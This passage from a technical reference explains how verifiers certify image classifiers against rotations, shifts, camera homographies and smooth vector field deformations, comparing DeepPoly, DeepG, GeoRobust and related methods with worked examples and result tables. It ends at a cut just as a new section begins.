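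A sharp edge is the worst case. If the two halves differed by only 0.2, a shift of t pixels would produce an ℓ∞ distance of 0.2t, and the certificate for 0.1 would cover shifts of up to half a pixel. A noise certificate covers some very small movements, and larger ones in smooth images. But MNIST digits are nearly pure black and white, and most photographs contain some sharp edges.

The same limit applies to rotations. If the black and white image rotates by an angle θ around its centre, a pixel beside the edge in the top row, 13.5 pixels above the centre, moves 13.5·sin θ pixels across the edge. This distance reaches a tenth of a pixel at about 0.4°, whereas the attacks above used angles of up to 30°.

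A larger ball does not solve the problem. Covering half a pixel of movement at a sharp edge requires ε = 0.5, and at that radius the ball around every image contains the same uniform grey picture, so all certified images would have to share its class.

The conflict is less absolute in the ℓ2 norm but still serious. A ball that contains the one-pixel shift has a radius of about 5.3, so it also contains every image made by switching any 28 pixels between black and white. Those 28 pixels can form a bar two pixels thick and fourteen long, which can turn a 1 into a 7. A classifier should label some of these images differently from the original, so no verifier should certify the ball.

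### A line inside a box

The ball is so large because it lets every pixel change by the same amount, including the hundreds that a shift does not change. A smaller input set gives each pixel its own range. For shifts of up to one pixel, the 28 edge pixels get the range from 0 to 1 and all others stay fixed. This box does not contain the uniform grey picture, and a proof for the whole box also covers all the shifts. In the two-pixel network from the earlier sections, the ranges also came from moving pixels this way, and the proof succeeded.

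However, the box treats the 28 pixels as independent. It has 2²⁸ corners, about 268 million images in which each edge pixel is either black or white. Of these, only the original image and the one shifted by a full pixel are real shifts. The rest have ragged edges that no shift produces.

These extra images can make a proof fail. Suppose the margin is 5, plus the sum of the upper 14 edge pixels, minus the sum of the lower 14. Every real shift gives all 28 pixels the same value, so the sums cancel and the margin is always 5. But the box also contains the image in which the upper pixels are black and the lower ones white, and there the margin is 5 − 14 = −9. Even a complete verifier would correctly return this image as a counterexample for the box, although no real shift produces it. Case splits remove errors that arise inside the network, but this error is already present in the input.

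The true set of shifted images is a line segment from the original image to the one shifted by a full pixel. It has one dimension, while the box has 28.

The path bends when the shift exceeds one pixel. Between one and two pixels, the first column stays white while the next column changes, so the set consists of two segments that meet at a corner. Any convex set that contains both segments must also contain the image halfway between their far ends, in which both columns are grey, even though no shift produces that blurred edge.

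Diagonal shifts follow a curve. Take a single white pixel on a black background and move it by t along both axes. Interpolation spreads it over four pixels:

- the original position gets (1 − t)²
- the two positions beside it get t(1 − t) each
- the diagonal position gets t²

At t = 0.5, all four values are 0.25. The midpoint of the straight line between the first and last images instead has 0.5 at the two ends of the diagonal and 0 at the other two positions.

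Rotation adds sines and cosines to the formula for each pixel's value. It also adds kinks, because interpolation switches to a different group of four pixels whenever the point it reads from crosses a grid line. A pixel ten pixels from the centre moves more than five pixels along an arc in a 30° rotation, so it crosses several grid lines. Batten and colleagues describe the resulting pixel value as a nonlinear and nonsmooth function of the transformation's parameters.

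### Which input sets do the verifiers accept?

The founding methods differ in what they allow the user to specify.

| Method | Input sets in the original publication | Segment of one-axis shifts |
|---|---|---|
| Reluplex | anything that linear equations and inequalities describe | exact |
| AI2 | zonotopes, including boxes and line segments | exact |
| Wong and Kolter | ℓp balls | not included |
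| CROWN | ℓp balls | not included |

Encoding the segment in Reluplex requires 27 equations that set the edge pixels equal to each other, and a range from 0 to 1 for one of them. Katz and colleagues used the ℓ∞ ball for their robustness tests, but the algorithm does not depend on it.

The restriction in the last two rows is shallow. Both methods end with a linear function of the pixels, with coefficients v, and subtract ε times a norm of v to find its smallest value over the ball. For the segment, let d be the shifted image minus the original x. The smallest value of v·(x + td) for t between 0 and 1 is

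v·x + min(0, v·d).

This formula replaces the norm term for both the margin and the ranges of the hidden units, and the rest of the backward pass stays the same. Wong and Kolter make the same kind of replacement when they switch from one ℓp ball to another. In the example with the margin of 5, v·d is the sum of fourteen coefficients of 1 and fourteen of −1, so it is 0 and the bound is exactly 5.

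DeepPoly takes linear constraints on the pixels as input. Dimitrov and colleagues say that geometric transformations "do not yield such linear regions". This is true of rotations and diagonal shifts, but the segment above is an exception.

The file format researchers use to exchange verification problems could impose its own limits. The competition uses VNN-LIB, which describes a claim in one file and refers to a network stored in a separate file in the common ONNX format. *Supporting Standardization of Neural Networks Verification with VNN-LIB and CoCoNet* (Demarchi, Guidotti and colleagues, 2023) describes version 1.0. A claim consists of a precondition, which places the input in a union of bounded sets, and a postcondition on the output. The paper's example is a cruise control network with three inputs. If the car's speed is between 0 and 50, its speed relative to the car ahead is between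 −50 and 50, and the distance is between 0 and 150, then the acceleration must be between −3 and 1. Each input has its own range, so the input set is a box.

Sources disagree on whether version 1.0 also allows equations between pixels. Ladner and colleagues say it could not express linear arithmetic constraints, but Roy, Antony and colleagues (2026), in *VNN-LIB 2.0*, write that both versions provide the same arithmetic operations. Both also note that version 1.0 had no formal syntax and that different verifiers accepted different variants of it, which probably explains the disagreement.

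Version 2.0, whose release Daggitt (2025), in *Release of Version 2.0 of VNN-LIB standard*, announced in December 2025, has an exact grammar. It allows comparisons, addition, subtraction and multiplication, joined by "and" and "or". The segment needs 27 lines such as

`(assert (== X[0,13] X[1,13]))`

and a range for one pixel. Multiplication makes even the diagonal shift expressible. If b and c are the values at the two side positions and q is the value at the diagonal one, then b + q = t(1 − t) + t² = t. The conditions c = b and q = (b + q)·(b + q), together with a similar equation for the original position and b ≥ 0, therefore describe the curve exactly.

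Rotations are harder to write down because the grammar has no sine or cosine, and every variable must belong to a declared network, so there is no direct way to introduce an angle. Even if the format can express a set, a verifier may not be able to handle it. Roy and colleagues expect some tools to adopt version 2.0 without support for nonlinear arithmetic, and in the 2026 competition verifiers fell back on the 1.0 version of a problem when they encountered something they did not recognise.

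The user can get around the format by making the transformation part of the network. For the shifted edge, the user adds a linear first layer that takes the single number t and outputs the image x + td. The precondition is then 0 ≤ t ≤ 1, which even version 1.0 can express. A first layer for rotations needs trigonometric functions, which α,β-CROWN accepts but Demarchi and colleagues do not list among the operations for version 1.0. Batten and colleagues note that an earlier method of this type, used with standard verifiers, gave looser bounds than methods that treat the transformation as a whole.

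### Does "cannot be applied" hold?

Ruoss and colleagues study vector field deformations and write that existing certification methods "cannot be applied to our setting". The methods they call limited to noise-based perturbations include Reluplex, AI2, DeepZ, CROWN and the method of Wong and Kolter. Batten and colleagues make the weaker claim that ℓp verifiers cannot certify rotations and similar transformations "out of the box".

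Gehr and colleagues had been more optimistic about rotations and shifts. They expected sets of zonotopes to enclose these transformations precisely because they have few parameters, but did not test this. They were right about shifts along one axis. The segment is a zonotope with one noise symbol e, in which each of the 28 edge pixels has the value 0.5 + 0.5e. AI2 can take this set as input with no new rule for any layer, as it did with the line segments in the experiments on defences.

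The diagonal shift tests the argument on a curve. All four pixel values are linear in t and q = t²:

(1 − t)² = 1 − 2t + q
t(1 − t) = t − q

For t between 0 and 1, the parabola t² lies between the lines t − 0.25 and t. One noise symbol e1 can therefore represent t, and another, e2, can cover the gap between the lines:

t = 0.5 + 0.5e1
q = 0.375 + 0.5e1 + 0.125e2

Substituting these gives a zonotope for the four pixels:

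- original position: 0.375 − 0.5e1 + 0.125e2
- each side position: 0.125 − 0.125e2
- diagonal position: 0.375 + 0.5e1 + 0.125e2

This zonotope contains the whole curve and some images that are not on it. In every image it contains, as in every real shift, the two side pixels have the same value and the four values add up to 1. In the box with a separate range for each pixel, the total could be anything from 0 to 2.5.

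Using more zonotopes makes the enclosure tighter. If t covers an interval of width w, the coefficient of e2 is w²/8. Cutting the range into ten equal pieces reduces this coefficient from 0.125 to 0.00125, but requires running the verifier ten times. With two or three parameters, the number of pieces grows quickly but remains manageable if the pieces don't have to be very small.

The argument from few parameters fails for vector fields. A deformation of an MNIST image has two displacements for each of 784 pixels, or 1,568 parameters, and halving each parameter's range would produce 2¹⁵⁶⁸ pieces. Ruoss and colleagues have a stronger case here, because the founding publications contain no suitable description of the input set, but "cannot be applied" is still too strong if it refers to the verifiers themselves. Ruoss and colleagues compute a range for each pixel, add linear constraints for smooth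 deformations, and pass the result to existing verifiers, including DeepPoly. Batten and colleagues likewise say that ℓp-based verifiers can handle the remaining verification once a suitable enclosure replaces the set of transformed images.

The difficulty is therefore in describing the set of transformed images, not in propagating it through the network. The proof needs an enclosure that the verifier accepts, that is tight enough for the proof to succeed, and that provably contains every transformed image. Sampling cannot prove containment, because a pixel's value may leave the enclosure between two sampled angles.

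## How were verifiers extended to rotations, scalings and shifts?

The extensions all treat the parameters of the transformation (the angle, scale factor or shift) as the unknowns, instead of the pixel values. For each pixel, a program computes bounds on its value that hold over the whole range of the parameters. A verifier then checks the network on every image within those bounds.

### One pixel as a function of the angle

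Balunović, Baader and colleagues, in *Certifying Geometric Robustness of Neural Networks*, illustrate the problem with one pixel of an MNIST digit. It lies 2.5 columns to the right of the image's centre and half a row above it. When the image turns by an angle θ, this pixel takes its new value from a point of the old image with the coordinates

column: 2.5·cos θ − 0.5·sin θ
row: 2.5·sin θ + 0.5·cos θ.

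The sines and cosines make the pixel's value a curved function of θ. The curve can also have a kink wherever the point crosses a grid line. Here the point crosses a row of pixels at 24.7° and a column at 42.7°, so the curve has three pieces between 0° and 45°. At 45°, the pixel's value is about 0.30. Each of the other pixels has its own curve, with kinks at different angles.

### Finitely many images

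According to Batten and colleagues, Pei and colleagues avoided these curves in 2017 by allowing only finitely many transformations and running the network on each transformed image. This gives an exact answer if the set of images really is finite, as it is, for example, when a program rotates an image by copying the nearest old pixel instead of interpolating. Each pixel then changes only at certain angles, and the whole image stays the same between one such angle and the next.

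With interpolation, the set of transformed images is infinite, so checking finitely many angles is a thorough test but not a proof of robustness. Wang, Xu and colleagues (2023) point out in *Towards Verifying the Geometric Robustness of Large-Scale Neural Networks* that the number of images to check also grows exponentially with the number of parameters. For example, a hundred values for each of three parameters produce a million images.

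### A range for each pixel

DeepPoly was the first verifier to prove robustness to rotations with interpolation. Singh and colleagues ran the rotation algorithm in interval arithmetic on an interval of angles, which gave a range for every pixel. These ranges don't capture how pixel values depend on each other, as the shifted edge in the previous section showed, so the intervals of angles have to be short.

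Their program therefore divides the full range of angles into batches and each batch into parts. It computes pixel ranges for every part, then takes the smallest box that contains the ranges of all the parts in a batch. DeepPoly then runs once per batch. The test used one MNIST image of a 3 and a fully connected network with 610 hidden units. Each pixel could first change by up to 0.001, and the image could then turn by any angle from −45° to 65°.

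| Batches | Parts per batch | Time for the ranges | Time for DeepPoly | Proved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.5 s | 1.9 s | no |
| 1 | 10,000 | 22 s | 1.8 s | no |
| 220 | 1 | 1.2 s | 5 min 51 s | no |
| 220 | 300 | 2 min 29 s | 5 min 30 s | yes |

The failures in the second and third rows have different causes. With 10,000 parts, the ranges are computed quite precisely, but a single box that contains the digit at every angle across 110° also contains many images that are not rotations of it. Each of the 220 batches covers only half a degree, but interval arithmetic over half a degree still makes some ranges too wide. The proof needed both kinds of splitting and took about eight minutes for one image.

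### Lines instead of ranges

DeepG (Balunović et al., 2019) bounds each pixel's value from below and above by linear functions of the transformation's parameters. For a rotation, where the only parameter is the angle θ, these bounds are two straight lines.

Bounding each pixel by lines in the transformation parameters preserves relationships between pixels that plain ranges lose. Suppose θ goes from 0 to 1, one pixel equals θ and another equals 1 − θ, each to within 0.05, and the margin is the sum of the two pixels minus 0.5. Plain ranges allow both pixels to be 0 at once, which gives a lower bound of −0.5. With the lines, the sum is at least 0.9, so the margin is at least 0.4. To use the lines, DeepPoly expresses the margin in terms of the pixels as before, then replaces each pixel with one of its lines and minimises the result over the parameters.

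DeepG finds each line in three steps, which Balunović and colleagues work through for the pixel above.

1. It samples the curve. The angles 0.1, 0.2, 0.4, 0.5 and 0.7 (in radians, so from about 6° to 40°) give the values 0.98, 0.97, 0.92, 0.79 and 0.44. A linear program then finds the line that lies on or below all five samples with the smallest average gap. The result is 1.07 − 0.9θ, which passes through the first and last samples.
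2. It bounds the error. The line may rise above the curve at angles that nobody sampled, so the program searches for the largest violation between 0° and 45°. It finds 0.08, with a tolerance of 0.02.
3. It lowers the line by the violation plus the tolerance. The corrected line, 0.97 − 0.9θ, lies below the curve at every angle in the range.

The second step provides the guarantee by using a limit on how steep the violation can be. If the violation is 0.05 in the middle of an interval of width 0.1, and its slope never exceeds 2 in that interval, it is at most 0.05 + 0.05 × 2 = 0.15 anywhere in the interval. DeepG computes the slope limits with interval arithmetic and keeps dividing the interval with the highest bound until the tolerance is met, a technique known as Lipschitz optimisation. The samples affect only how tight the line is. With enough samples, the line's average gap is, with high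 probability, within the tolerance of the best possible line's gap.

Balunović and colleagues compared DeepG with plain ranges on up to 100 test images per setting. Both methods cut the parameter range into the same pieces and passed their bounds to DeepPoly. The networks were trained with transformed images and adversarial noise. The percentages cover only images that the network classified correctly before any transformation.

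| Data | Transformations, in any combination | Plain ranges | DeepG |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | rotation ±30° | 7.1% | 87.8% |
| MNIST | shift ±2 pixels along both axes | 0.0% | 77.0% |
| MNIST | scaling ±5%, rotation ±5°, contrast ±5%, brightness ±0.01 | 0.0% | 34.0% |
| Fashion-MNIST | scaling ±20% | 19.1% | 70.8% |
| Fashion-MNIST | scaling ±3%, rotation ±3°, shear ±2% | 3.5% | 56.6% |
| CIFAR-10 | rotation ±10° | 28.4% | 87.8% |
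| CIFAR-10 | rotation ±2°, shear ±2% | 0.0% | 54.2% |

Training against noise helps here, most of all when combined with training on shifted images. For the two-pixel shifts, DeepG certified 12.0% of the images on an ordinary MNIST network, 20.2% after adversarial training against noise, 46.5% after training on randomly shifted images, and 77.0% after both. Balunović and colleagues explain that the slack in the enclosure acts like noise in the pixel values. A network has to withstand both the shift itself and the extra images that the bounds include.

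The method also worked on two residual networks for CIFAR-10, at rotations of up to 2° in either direction. On the more accurate network, which classified 83.8% of unaltered images correctly, DeepG certified 91.1%, compared with 1.3% for plain ranges. Verification took almost nine minutes per image on this network and 27 minutes on the larger one.

### The transformation as extra layers

Mohapatra and colleagues took a different route in 2020 with Semantify-NN, which puts the transformation into extra layers in front of the network, the device described in the previous section. Interpolation suits this approach quite well. Along one axis, the weight of old pixel number m for a point at position t is max(0, 1 − |t − m|), which ReLUs express exactly:

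ReLU(1 − ReLU(t − m) − ReLU(m − t))

A shift along one axis needs nothing more. Diagonal shifts also need products of two such weights, and rotations need sines and cosines.

A standard verifier relaxes each of these operations separately, and the errors add up before the image reaches the network. DeepG's lines bound the whole calculation from angle to pixel value at once. Balunović and colleagues measured the difference by giving DeepPoly special rules for the additions and multiplications inside a transformation. For shifts of up to a quarter of a pixel, this certified 14% of the images, compared with 0% for plain ranges and 90% for DeepG. For scalings of ±4%, it certified 23%, compared with 0% for plain ranges and 75% for DeepG.

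Yang, Laurel and colleagues (2022) state in *Provable Defense Against Geometric Transformations* that Semantify-NN is strictly less precise than DeepG, and that rotation is the only transformation with interpolation it handles. However, its published results do not look worse. Wang and colleagues list at most 92.48% certified for Semantify-NN for rotations of ±50° on MNIST, against at most 85.8% for DeepG. They took both figures from earlier comparisons, which may have used different networks, so they do not show which method is better.

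### Several lines per pixel

A single upper line fits the example pixel badly because the pixel's five sampled values curve downwards. Before any correction, the best line above them is 1.02 − 0.25θ. This line still allows a value of 0.82 at 45°, although the pixel has dropped to 0.44 at 40°.

Batten and colleagues use several lines, dividing the parameter range into parts and fitting one line to the samples in each. Every line must stay above the samples in all parts. If the range is cut at 0.45 radians, the first part gives the same line as before and the second gives 1.665 − 1.75θ. The pixel value must lie below both lines, so its upper limit at 45° drops from 0.82 to 0.29. Lower bounds work the same way, and a Lipschitz search again corrects the result.

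All of these bounds are linear inequalities, so the enclosure stays convex and one run of the verifier covers the whole parameter range. Splitting the range instead would require a separate run for each piece. But because the enclosure is convex, adding more lines can shrink it no further than the convex hull of the curve, which is wide when the curve rises and falls several times.

Batten and colleagues tested this on 50 MNIST images with VENUS, a complete verifier based on mixed-integer programming, without splitting the range. On a convolutional network, using two lines per bound instead of one raised the share of images certified from 20% to 48% for rotations of 10°, and from 18% to 50% for shears. The average time for the rotations fell from about 24 to 17 minutes because the tighter input shortened the search. On a six-layer fully connected network, neither version certified more than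 2% of images for any transformation.

When they split the range into small pieces, as Balunović and colleagues had done, the extra lines mattered less:

| Data and transformation | DeepG | One line per bound, VENUS | Two lines per bound, VENUS |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, rotation ±30° | 87.8% | 90.8% | 92.9% |
| CIFAR-10, rotation ±2° and shear ±2% | 54.2% | 65.0% | 66.0% |

Most curves are nearly straight over a small piece. On CIFAR-10, nearly all the improvement came with the switch to VENUS, which also received the limits on each pixel's value.

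Batten and colleagues' counts of counterexamples need some caution. For shears on a two-layer network, they report valid counterexamples for 80% of the images with single lines and for 74% with two, while the certified share rises from 20% to 26%. A certified image cannot have a real counterexample, so at most 74% of the images can have one. Some of the counterexamples found with single lines must therefore have been images that lay inside the looser enclosure but that no shear produces.

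### Faster bounds, and networks trained for them

Yang and colleagues returned to plain ranges and made them fast to compute. In their Fast Geometric Verifier, the interpolation weights depend on the transformation and the size of the image, but not on its content. The program can therefore compute the weights once for each piece of the parameter range, then apply them to a batch of images on a graphics processor. More than 99% of the weights are typically zero, so it stores only the nonzero ones. Interval bound propagation then carries the ranges through the network. Each run is so quick that the program can split the parameter range into far smaller pieces than was practical for DeepG.

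The speed also makes the bounds usable in training. For each small batch of training images, the program picks a random parameter value θ and a small interval around it, from θ − ν to θ + ν. The loss is

κ · (loss on the image transformed by θ) + (1 − κ) · (interval loss over the small interval),

where κ sets the balance between ordinary accuracy and robustness. Because θ is new each time, training gradually covers the whole range.

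The next table shows the results of Yang and colleagues, who ran DeepG on 100 images and their own verifier on all 10,000 test images. The shares are of all images tested, including misclassified ones, which is why DeepG's CIFAR-10 figures are lower here than above.

| Data and transformations | DeepG | Time per image | Yang and colleagues | Time per image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, rotation ±30° | 86.0% | 19 s | 94.2% | 0.00045 s |
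| MNIST, shift ±2 pixels along both axes | 77.0% | 368 s | 89.8% | 0.009 s |
| MNIST, scaling ±5%, rotation ±5°, contrast ±5%, brightness ±0.01 | 34.0% | 155 s | 92.6% | 0.005 s |
| CIFAR-10, rotation ±10° | 65.0% | 78 s | 63.2% | 0.47 s |
| CIFAR-10, rotation ±2°, shear ±2% | 39.0% | 19 s | 51.0% | 0.26 s |
| CIFAR-10, scaling ±1%, rotation ±1°, contrast ±1%, brightness ±0.001 | 43.0% | 163 s | 42.3% | 2.7 s |

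The speedups range from 60 to about 42,600 times, but the verifiers ran on different networks, each trained to suit its verifier. On a network without such training, plain ranges would mostly fail, as they did in DeepG's experiments. As in noise certification, loose bounds on a network trained with those bounds can beat tight bounds on an ordinary network. The gain in certified images is much less clear on CIFAR-10 than on MNIST.

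Yang and colleagues also trained a network that predicts a steering angle from a road image of 66 × 200 pixels. For rotations within ±2°, the certified range of its steering angles averaged 5.4°. An ordinarily trained network had a range of 180°, which guarantees nothing.

### Searching the parameters directly

GeoRobust, the program of Wang and colleagues, treats the network as a black box and searches for the parameters that give the smallest margin, without computing pixel bounds. A limit K on how fast the margin changes with the parameters lets one query bound the margin in a whole region, as the Lipschitz constant did for noise balls. The search divides the parameter space into cells, queries the network at their centres, and cuts the more promising cells into thirds.

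This needs only the network's outputs, so it works on very large models. For rotations of ±50° on MNIST, GeoRobust reports 98.2% of the images as robust and takes 0.18 seconds per image. Wang and colleagues also ran it on eighteen ImageNet classifiers, combining rotations of ±20°, scalings of ±10% and shifts of up to 22.4 pixels. The best classifier, a large vision transformer named BEiT, had an accuracy of 85.6% on unaltered images and 65.6% under the worst transformations the search found. The program's lower bound for accuracy under these transformations was 58.2%.

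The search provably gets within any chosen distance ε of the true minimum, provided that the margin has a finite slope limit K. With n parameters, it may need on the order of (K/ε)ⁿ iterations. If K/ε is 100, that is about a hundred iterations for one parameter and a hundred million for four.

But when the search stops early, GeoRobust has to estimate K from the largest slope between points it has queried, and this estimate can be too low. Two queries on either side of a narrow dip can return the same margin, which makes the estimated slope between them zero. The "verified" shares are therefore estimates, not certificates as defined in this reference. For rotations and scalings on MNIST and CIFAR-10, they agree exactly with a fine grid search, which is reassuring, but a grid search can miss the same dips. A strict proof would need a proven upper limit on the slope of the whole network over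 the parameter range.

### Moving objects and moving cameras

All the methods so far transform the whole picture at once. Estornell, Jung and Everett (2025), in *Verification of Visual Controllers via Compositional Geometric Transformations*, let separate objects move separately. They studied neural controllers that look at an image and choose an action, for example to balance a pole on a moving cart. Each object gets a mask α, which is 1 where the object covers the picture and 0 elsewhere. DeepG bounds the transformed object and its transformed mask, and the full image combines them:

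pixel = α · (object) + (1 − α) ·

CROWN then bounds these products, followed by the controller's action and the resulting motion. Repeating the calculation gives a region that contains every state the system could reach after several steps. Bounding one view took between 4 and 26 seconds for colour images of 100 × 100 pixels. The regions widen with every step, and the method needs a known model of the motion and a scene that divides cleanly into objects.

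A turning or travelling camera changes the picture in another way, because near parts of the scene shift more than distant ones and flat shapes look foreshortened. For a flat object such as a road sign, a formula called a homography maps one view to the other. Durand, Gariel and colleagues (2026), in *Lipschitz Optimization for Formal Verification of Homographies*, combined it with the method of Batten and colleagues. Suppose the camera turns sideways by an angle ψ, and let f be its focal length in pixels. On the horizontal line through the centre of the image, the pixel at distance c from the centre then reads from the distance

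f·(f·sin ψ + c·cos ψ)/(f·cos ψ − c·sin ψ).

With f = 100 and ψ = 5°, the central pixel takes its value from a point 8.7 pixels away, and the pixel at c = 50 from a point 11.4 pixels away. Unlike rotations and shifts, this transformation involves a division. The slope limits fail where the denominator reaches zero, but in the tests this happened only at angles of 72° or more, far outside the ranges of interest.

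Durand and colleagues used 100 images from each collection and networks from the verification competition that had not been trained for spatial transformations. The table shows the percentage of images certified.

| Camera movement | MNIST | CIFAR-10 | Traffic signs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Roll, 0° to 5° | 61 | 69 | 0 |
| Pitch, 0° to 5° | 5 | 10 | 0 |
| Yaw, 0° to 5° | 25 | 7 | 0 |
| One metre along x | 50 | 21 | 0 |
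| One metre along y | 73 | 83 | 0 |
| One metre along z | 53 | 24 | 0 |

The two easiest cases are roll, which is an ordinary rotation of the picture, and movement along y, which is an ordinary shear under the assumptions here. On the traffic signs, 178 runs timed out, so the zeros do not show that every image is vulnerable. For CIFAR-10, computing the pixel bounds took about half an hour per image, while the verifier took 41 seconds.

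In a more realistic test, the network had to decide whether a runway was visible from an approaching aircraft. The method certified 16% of the images for camera shifts of 10 centimetres and 1% for rotations of 1°. That network had not been trained for robustness either. The proofs also assume that nothing blocks the view of the flat surface and that the lens distortion is known.

### What is still out of reach

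Large ranges are still hard to certify without splitting them. On MNIST, Durand and colleagues certified 76% of the images against sideways camera turns of up to 1°, 25% up to 5° and none up to 10°. Splitting the range helps, but each added parameter multiplies the work, which is one reason the ranges are so much smaller when transformations are combined. In the last CIFAR-10 row of the comparison by Yang and colleagues, four parameters may each change by at most about 1% or 1°, and both methods certify fewer than half of the images.

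Large images are harder to certify. On TinyImageNet (64 × 64 pixels), Yang and colleagues' best network for rotations of ±5° classified 32.2% of the unaltered images correctly and 17.4% with a certificate. For full-sized ImageNet photographs, the options are GeoRobust, which gives estimates, and randomized smoothing, which gives guarantees that hold with high probability and is covered in a later section.

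A certificate also depends on exactly how the transformed images are produced, including what fills the gaps at the border. For camera rotations of up to 2.5° on CIFAR-10, Durand and colleagues certified 34% of the images when the gaps were black and 42% when they repeated the nearest edge pixels. A proof for black corners does not cover a photograph from a tilted camera, because its corners show more of the scene. A proof for rotations and shifts also does not cover bending of the image.

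## How are free-form deformations certified?

A vector field deformation gives every pixel its own displacement, so it can describe distortions that no single angle or scale factor can, such as those in a picture seen through uneven glass. Other researchers had used such deformations to fool classifiers before Ruoss and colleagues published the first method for proving that a network withstands them.

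### Two limits on a deformation

If a pixel in column i and row j has the displacement (v, w), its new value is the original image's value at the point (i + v, j + w), again computed by bilinear interpolation. Ruoss and colleagues consider only deformations that keep this point inside the image, so there are no gaps to fill at the border.

The first limit, δ, is the farthest any pixel may move. In the ℓ∞ version, each pixel may move by up to δ along each axis. The limit applies to movement rather than pixel values because, as the shifted edge showed, a tiny movement can change pixel values greatly.

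A limit on δ alone allows strange images. With δ = 1, one pixel can copy its left neighbour while the next copies its right neighbour, which makes the picture ragged. Ruoss and colleagues show one digit that looks obviously pixelated after such a deformation, and another, deformed smoothly, that still looks natural although its pixels may move by up to three positions.

The parameter γ limits how much the displacements of two neighbouring pixels may differ along each axis. A pixel's neighbours are those directly above, below, left and right of it. A shift has γ = 0 because all pixels move by the same amount. If γ is unlimited, every pixel can move independently.

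### Why the rotation tools do not fit

DeepG's lines are useful because all pixels share the transformation's parameters. In the earlier example, θ cancelled when the verifier added the pixels θ and 1 − θ.

In a vector field, the first pixel would be θ₁ and the second 1 − θ₂, where θ₁ and θ₂ need not be equal. Both pixels could then take their lowest values at once, as with plain ranges. There are also far too many parameters to split their ranges into small intervals.

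### The exact range of one pixel

Suppose first that γ is unlimited. With the ℓ∞ limit, the points that a pixel can take its value from form a square with sides of length 2δ, centred on the pixel. Grid lines cut this square into rectangles, and within each rectangle the interpolation uses the same four old pixels. Multiplying out the interpolation formula gives the value at a point (v, w) as

A + Bv + Cw + Dvw,

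where A, B, C and D depend only on those four pixels.

The highest and lowest values in a rectangle always occur on its boundary. When v is fixed, the formula is linear in w, so moving from any interior point to the edge in one direction along w never lowers the value, and moving to the edge in the other direction never raises it.

Along each side of the rectangle, v or w is constant, so the value is linear there and its extremes lie at the corners. For δ below 1, this leaves nine candidate points, whose displacements along each axis are −δ, 0 or δ. For δ between 1 and 2, there are 25. The program computes the value at each candidate and takes the smallest and largest.

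The candidates must include the grid points inside the square. For a single white pixel (1) on a black background (0), with δ = 0.5, the value is 0.25 at the four outer corners of the square, 0.5 at the middle of each side and 1 in the centre, so the range is 0.25 to 1. Checking only the outer corners would give 0.25 as both the minimum and the maximum.

With the ℓ1 limit, the square becomes a diamond. Its sloping sides need an extra candidate because the value along them is quadratic and can peak between the ends. With the ℓ2 limit, the boundary is a circle, and finding the candidates on it requires solving an equation of degree four.

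For example, suppose a black pixel has only one white neighbour, which touches it diagonally. For δ = 0.5, its highest possible value is 0.0625 with the ℓ1 limit, 0.125 with ℓ2 and 0.25 with ℓ∞. In the ℓ1 case, the diamond's corners all give 0, so a program that checked only the corners would compute an unsound range.

Ruoss and colleagues warn that approximate solutions of the degree-four equation could make the ranges unsound. But they solve it with the Durand–Kerner method, which is iterative and therefore also approximate. A strict guarantee for the ℓ2 limit would also need a bound on the remaining error.

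For greyscale images and unlimited γ, the box of all these ranges is exact. A moving pixel can take every value between its extremes independently of the other pixels, so every image in the box results from some deformation. Any counterexample that a complete verifier finds in this box therefore comes from a real deformation that causes the network to misclassify the image.

### Planes that carry the smoothness limit

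If γ is small, most images in the box are too ragged to be allowed. The verifier cannot apply the limit directly, because γ restricts displacements and the network receives pixel values. Ruoss and colleagues connect the two by enclosing each pixel's value between two planes. The lower plane has the form

λ0 + λ1·v + λ2·w,

where v and w are the pixel's own displacements. A linear program chooses the three numbers so that the plane lies on or below the pixel's value at every candidate point, with the smallest possible total gap. The upper plane works the same way from above.

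These planes need no correction after fitting, unlike DeepG's lines. Within each rectangle, the pixel's value minus the plane again has the form A + Bv + Cw + Dvw, so it is lowest at a corner. Every corner is a candidate point, where the difference is never negative.

DeepPoly's backward pass ends with a weighted sum of pixel values to minimise. With the smoothness limit, a linear program minimises this sum under these conditions:

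- Each pixel value lies within its range and between its two planes.
- Each displacement is at most δ along each axis.
- Neighbouring displacements differ by at most γ along each axis.

An MNIST image has 1,512 pairs of neighbouring pixels, and each pair has a limit along each axis. The same limits can be added to the mixed-integer encoding of the network.

Without the conditions on neighbours, the planes would add nothing, because each pixel could have the displacement that is worst for the proof, regardless of the others. A lower plane never lies above the pixel's value, so its lowest point cannot be higher than the bottom of the pixel's range. The planes help only when the smoothness limit prevents the pixels from all having their worst displacements at once.

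### The small network with a harder bias

The two-pixel network from the earlier sections comes from this setting. Its input ranges, x0 in [0, 0.25] and x1 in [0.25, 0.75], fit an image in which every row has the pixel values 0, 0, 0.5, 1 and the two inputs are the middle pixels. With δ = 0.5, the value of x0 can move halfway towards the 0.5 on its right, and the value of x1 can move halfway towards that of either neighbour.

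DeepPoly can certify the original network from these ranges alone, so Ruoss and colleagues make the problem harder by changing the constant in b from 0.125 to −0.125:

a = 2x0 − x1 + 0.25
b = x1 − x0 − 0.125

The margin is still ReLU(a) + ReLU(b). DeepPoly uses 0 as the lower line for the first ReLU and b as the lower line for the second, so the margin is at least

x1 − x0 − 0.125.

With plain ranges, the worst case has x1 = 0.25 and x0 = 0.25. The bound is −0.125 and the proof fails.

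Now let v be the horizontal displacement of x0 and w that of x1, each between −0.5 and 0.5. Vertical movement has no effect because all rows are the same. The planes needed here are

x0 ≤ 0.125 + 0.25v
x1 ≥ 0.5 + 0.5w.

Inserting them gives

margin ≥ 0.25 + 0.5w − 0.25v.

If v and w are independent, the worst case is w = −0.5 and v = 0.5, and the bound is again −0.125. But the two neighbouring pixels then move in opposite directions, and their displacements differ by 1.

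With γ = 0.25, v can be at most w + 0.25. When w is −0.5, v is therefore at most −0.25, and the bound becomes

0.25 − 0.25 + 0.0625 = 0.0625.

The bound is positive, so the network chooses class 2 for every deformation within both limits. For other values of γ up to 1, the bound is 0.125 − 0.25γ, so the proof succeeds when γ is below 0.5.

| Information used | Lower bound on the margin |
|---|---|
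| Pixel ranges | −0.125 |
| Planes, independent displacements | −0.125 |
| Planes with γ = 0.25 | 0.0625 |

This example can be certified without the smoothness limit. Adding the new a and b gives x0 + 0.125, and ReLU(a) + ReLU(b) is never less than a + b, so the margin is at least 0.125 throughout the box. CROWN would prove this from the ranges alone, because its rule uses a instead of 0 as the lower line for the first ReLU. A complete verifier would also succeed. The smoothness limit is strictly necessary only when the box contains images that the network misclassifies, and the experiments include many such cases.

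### What the method certified

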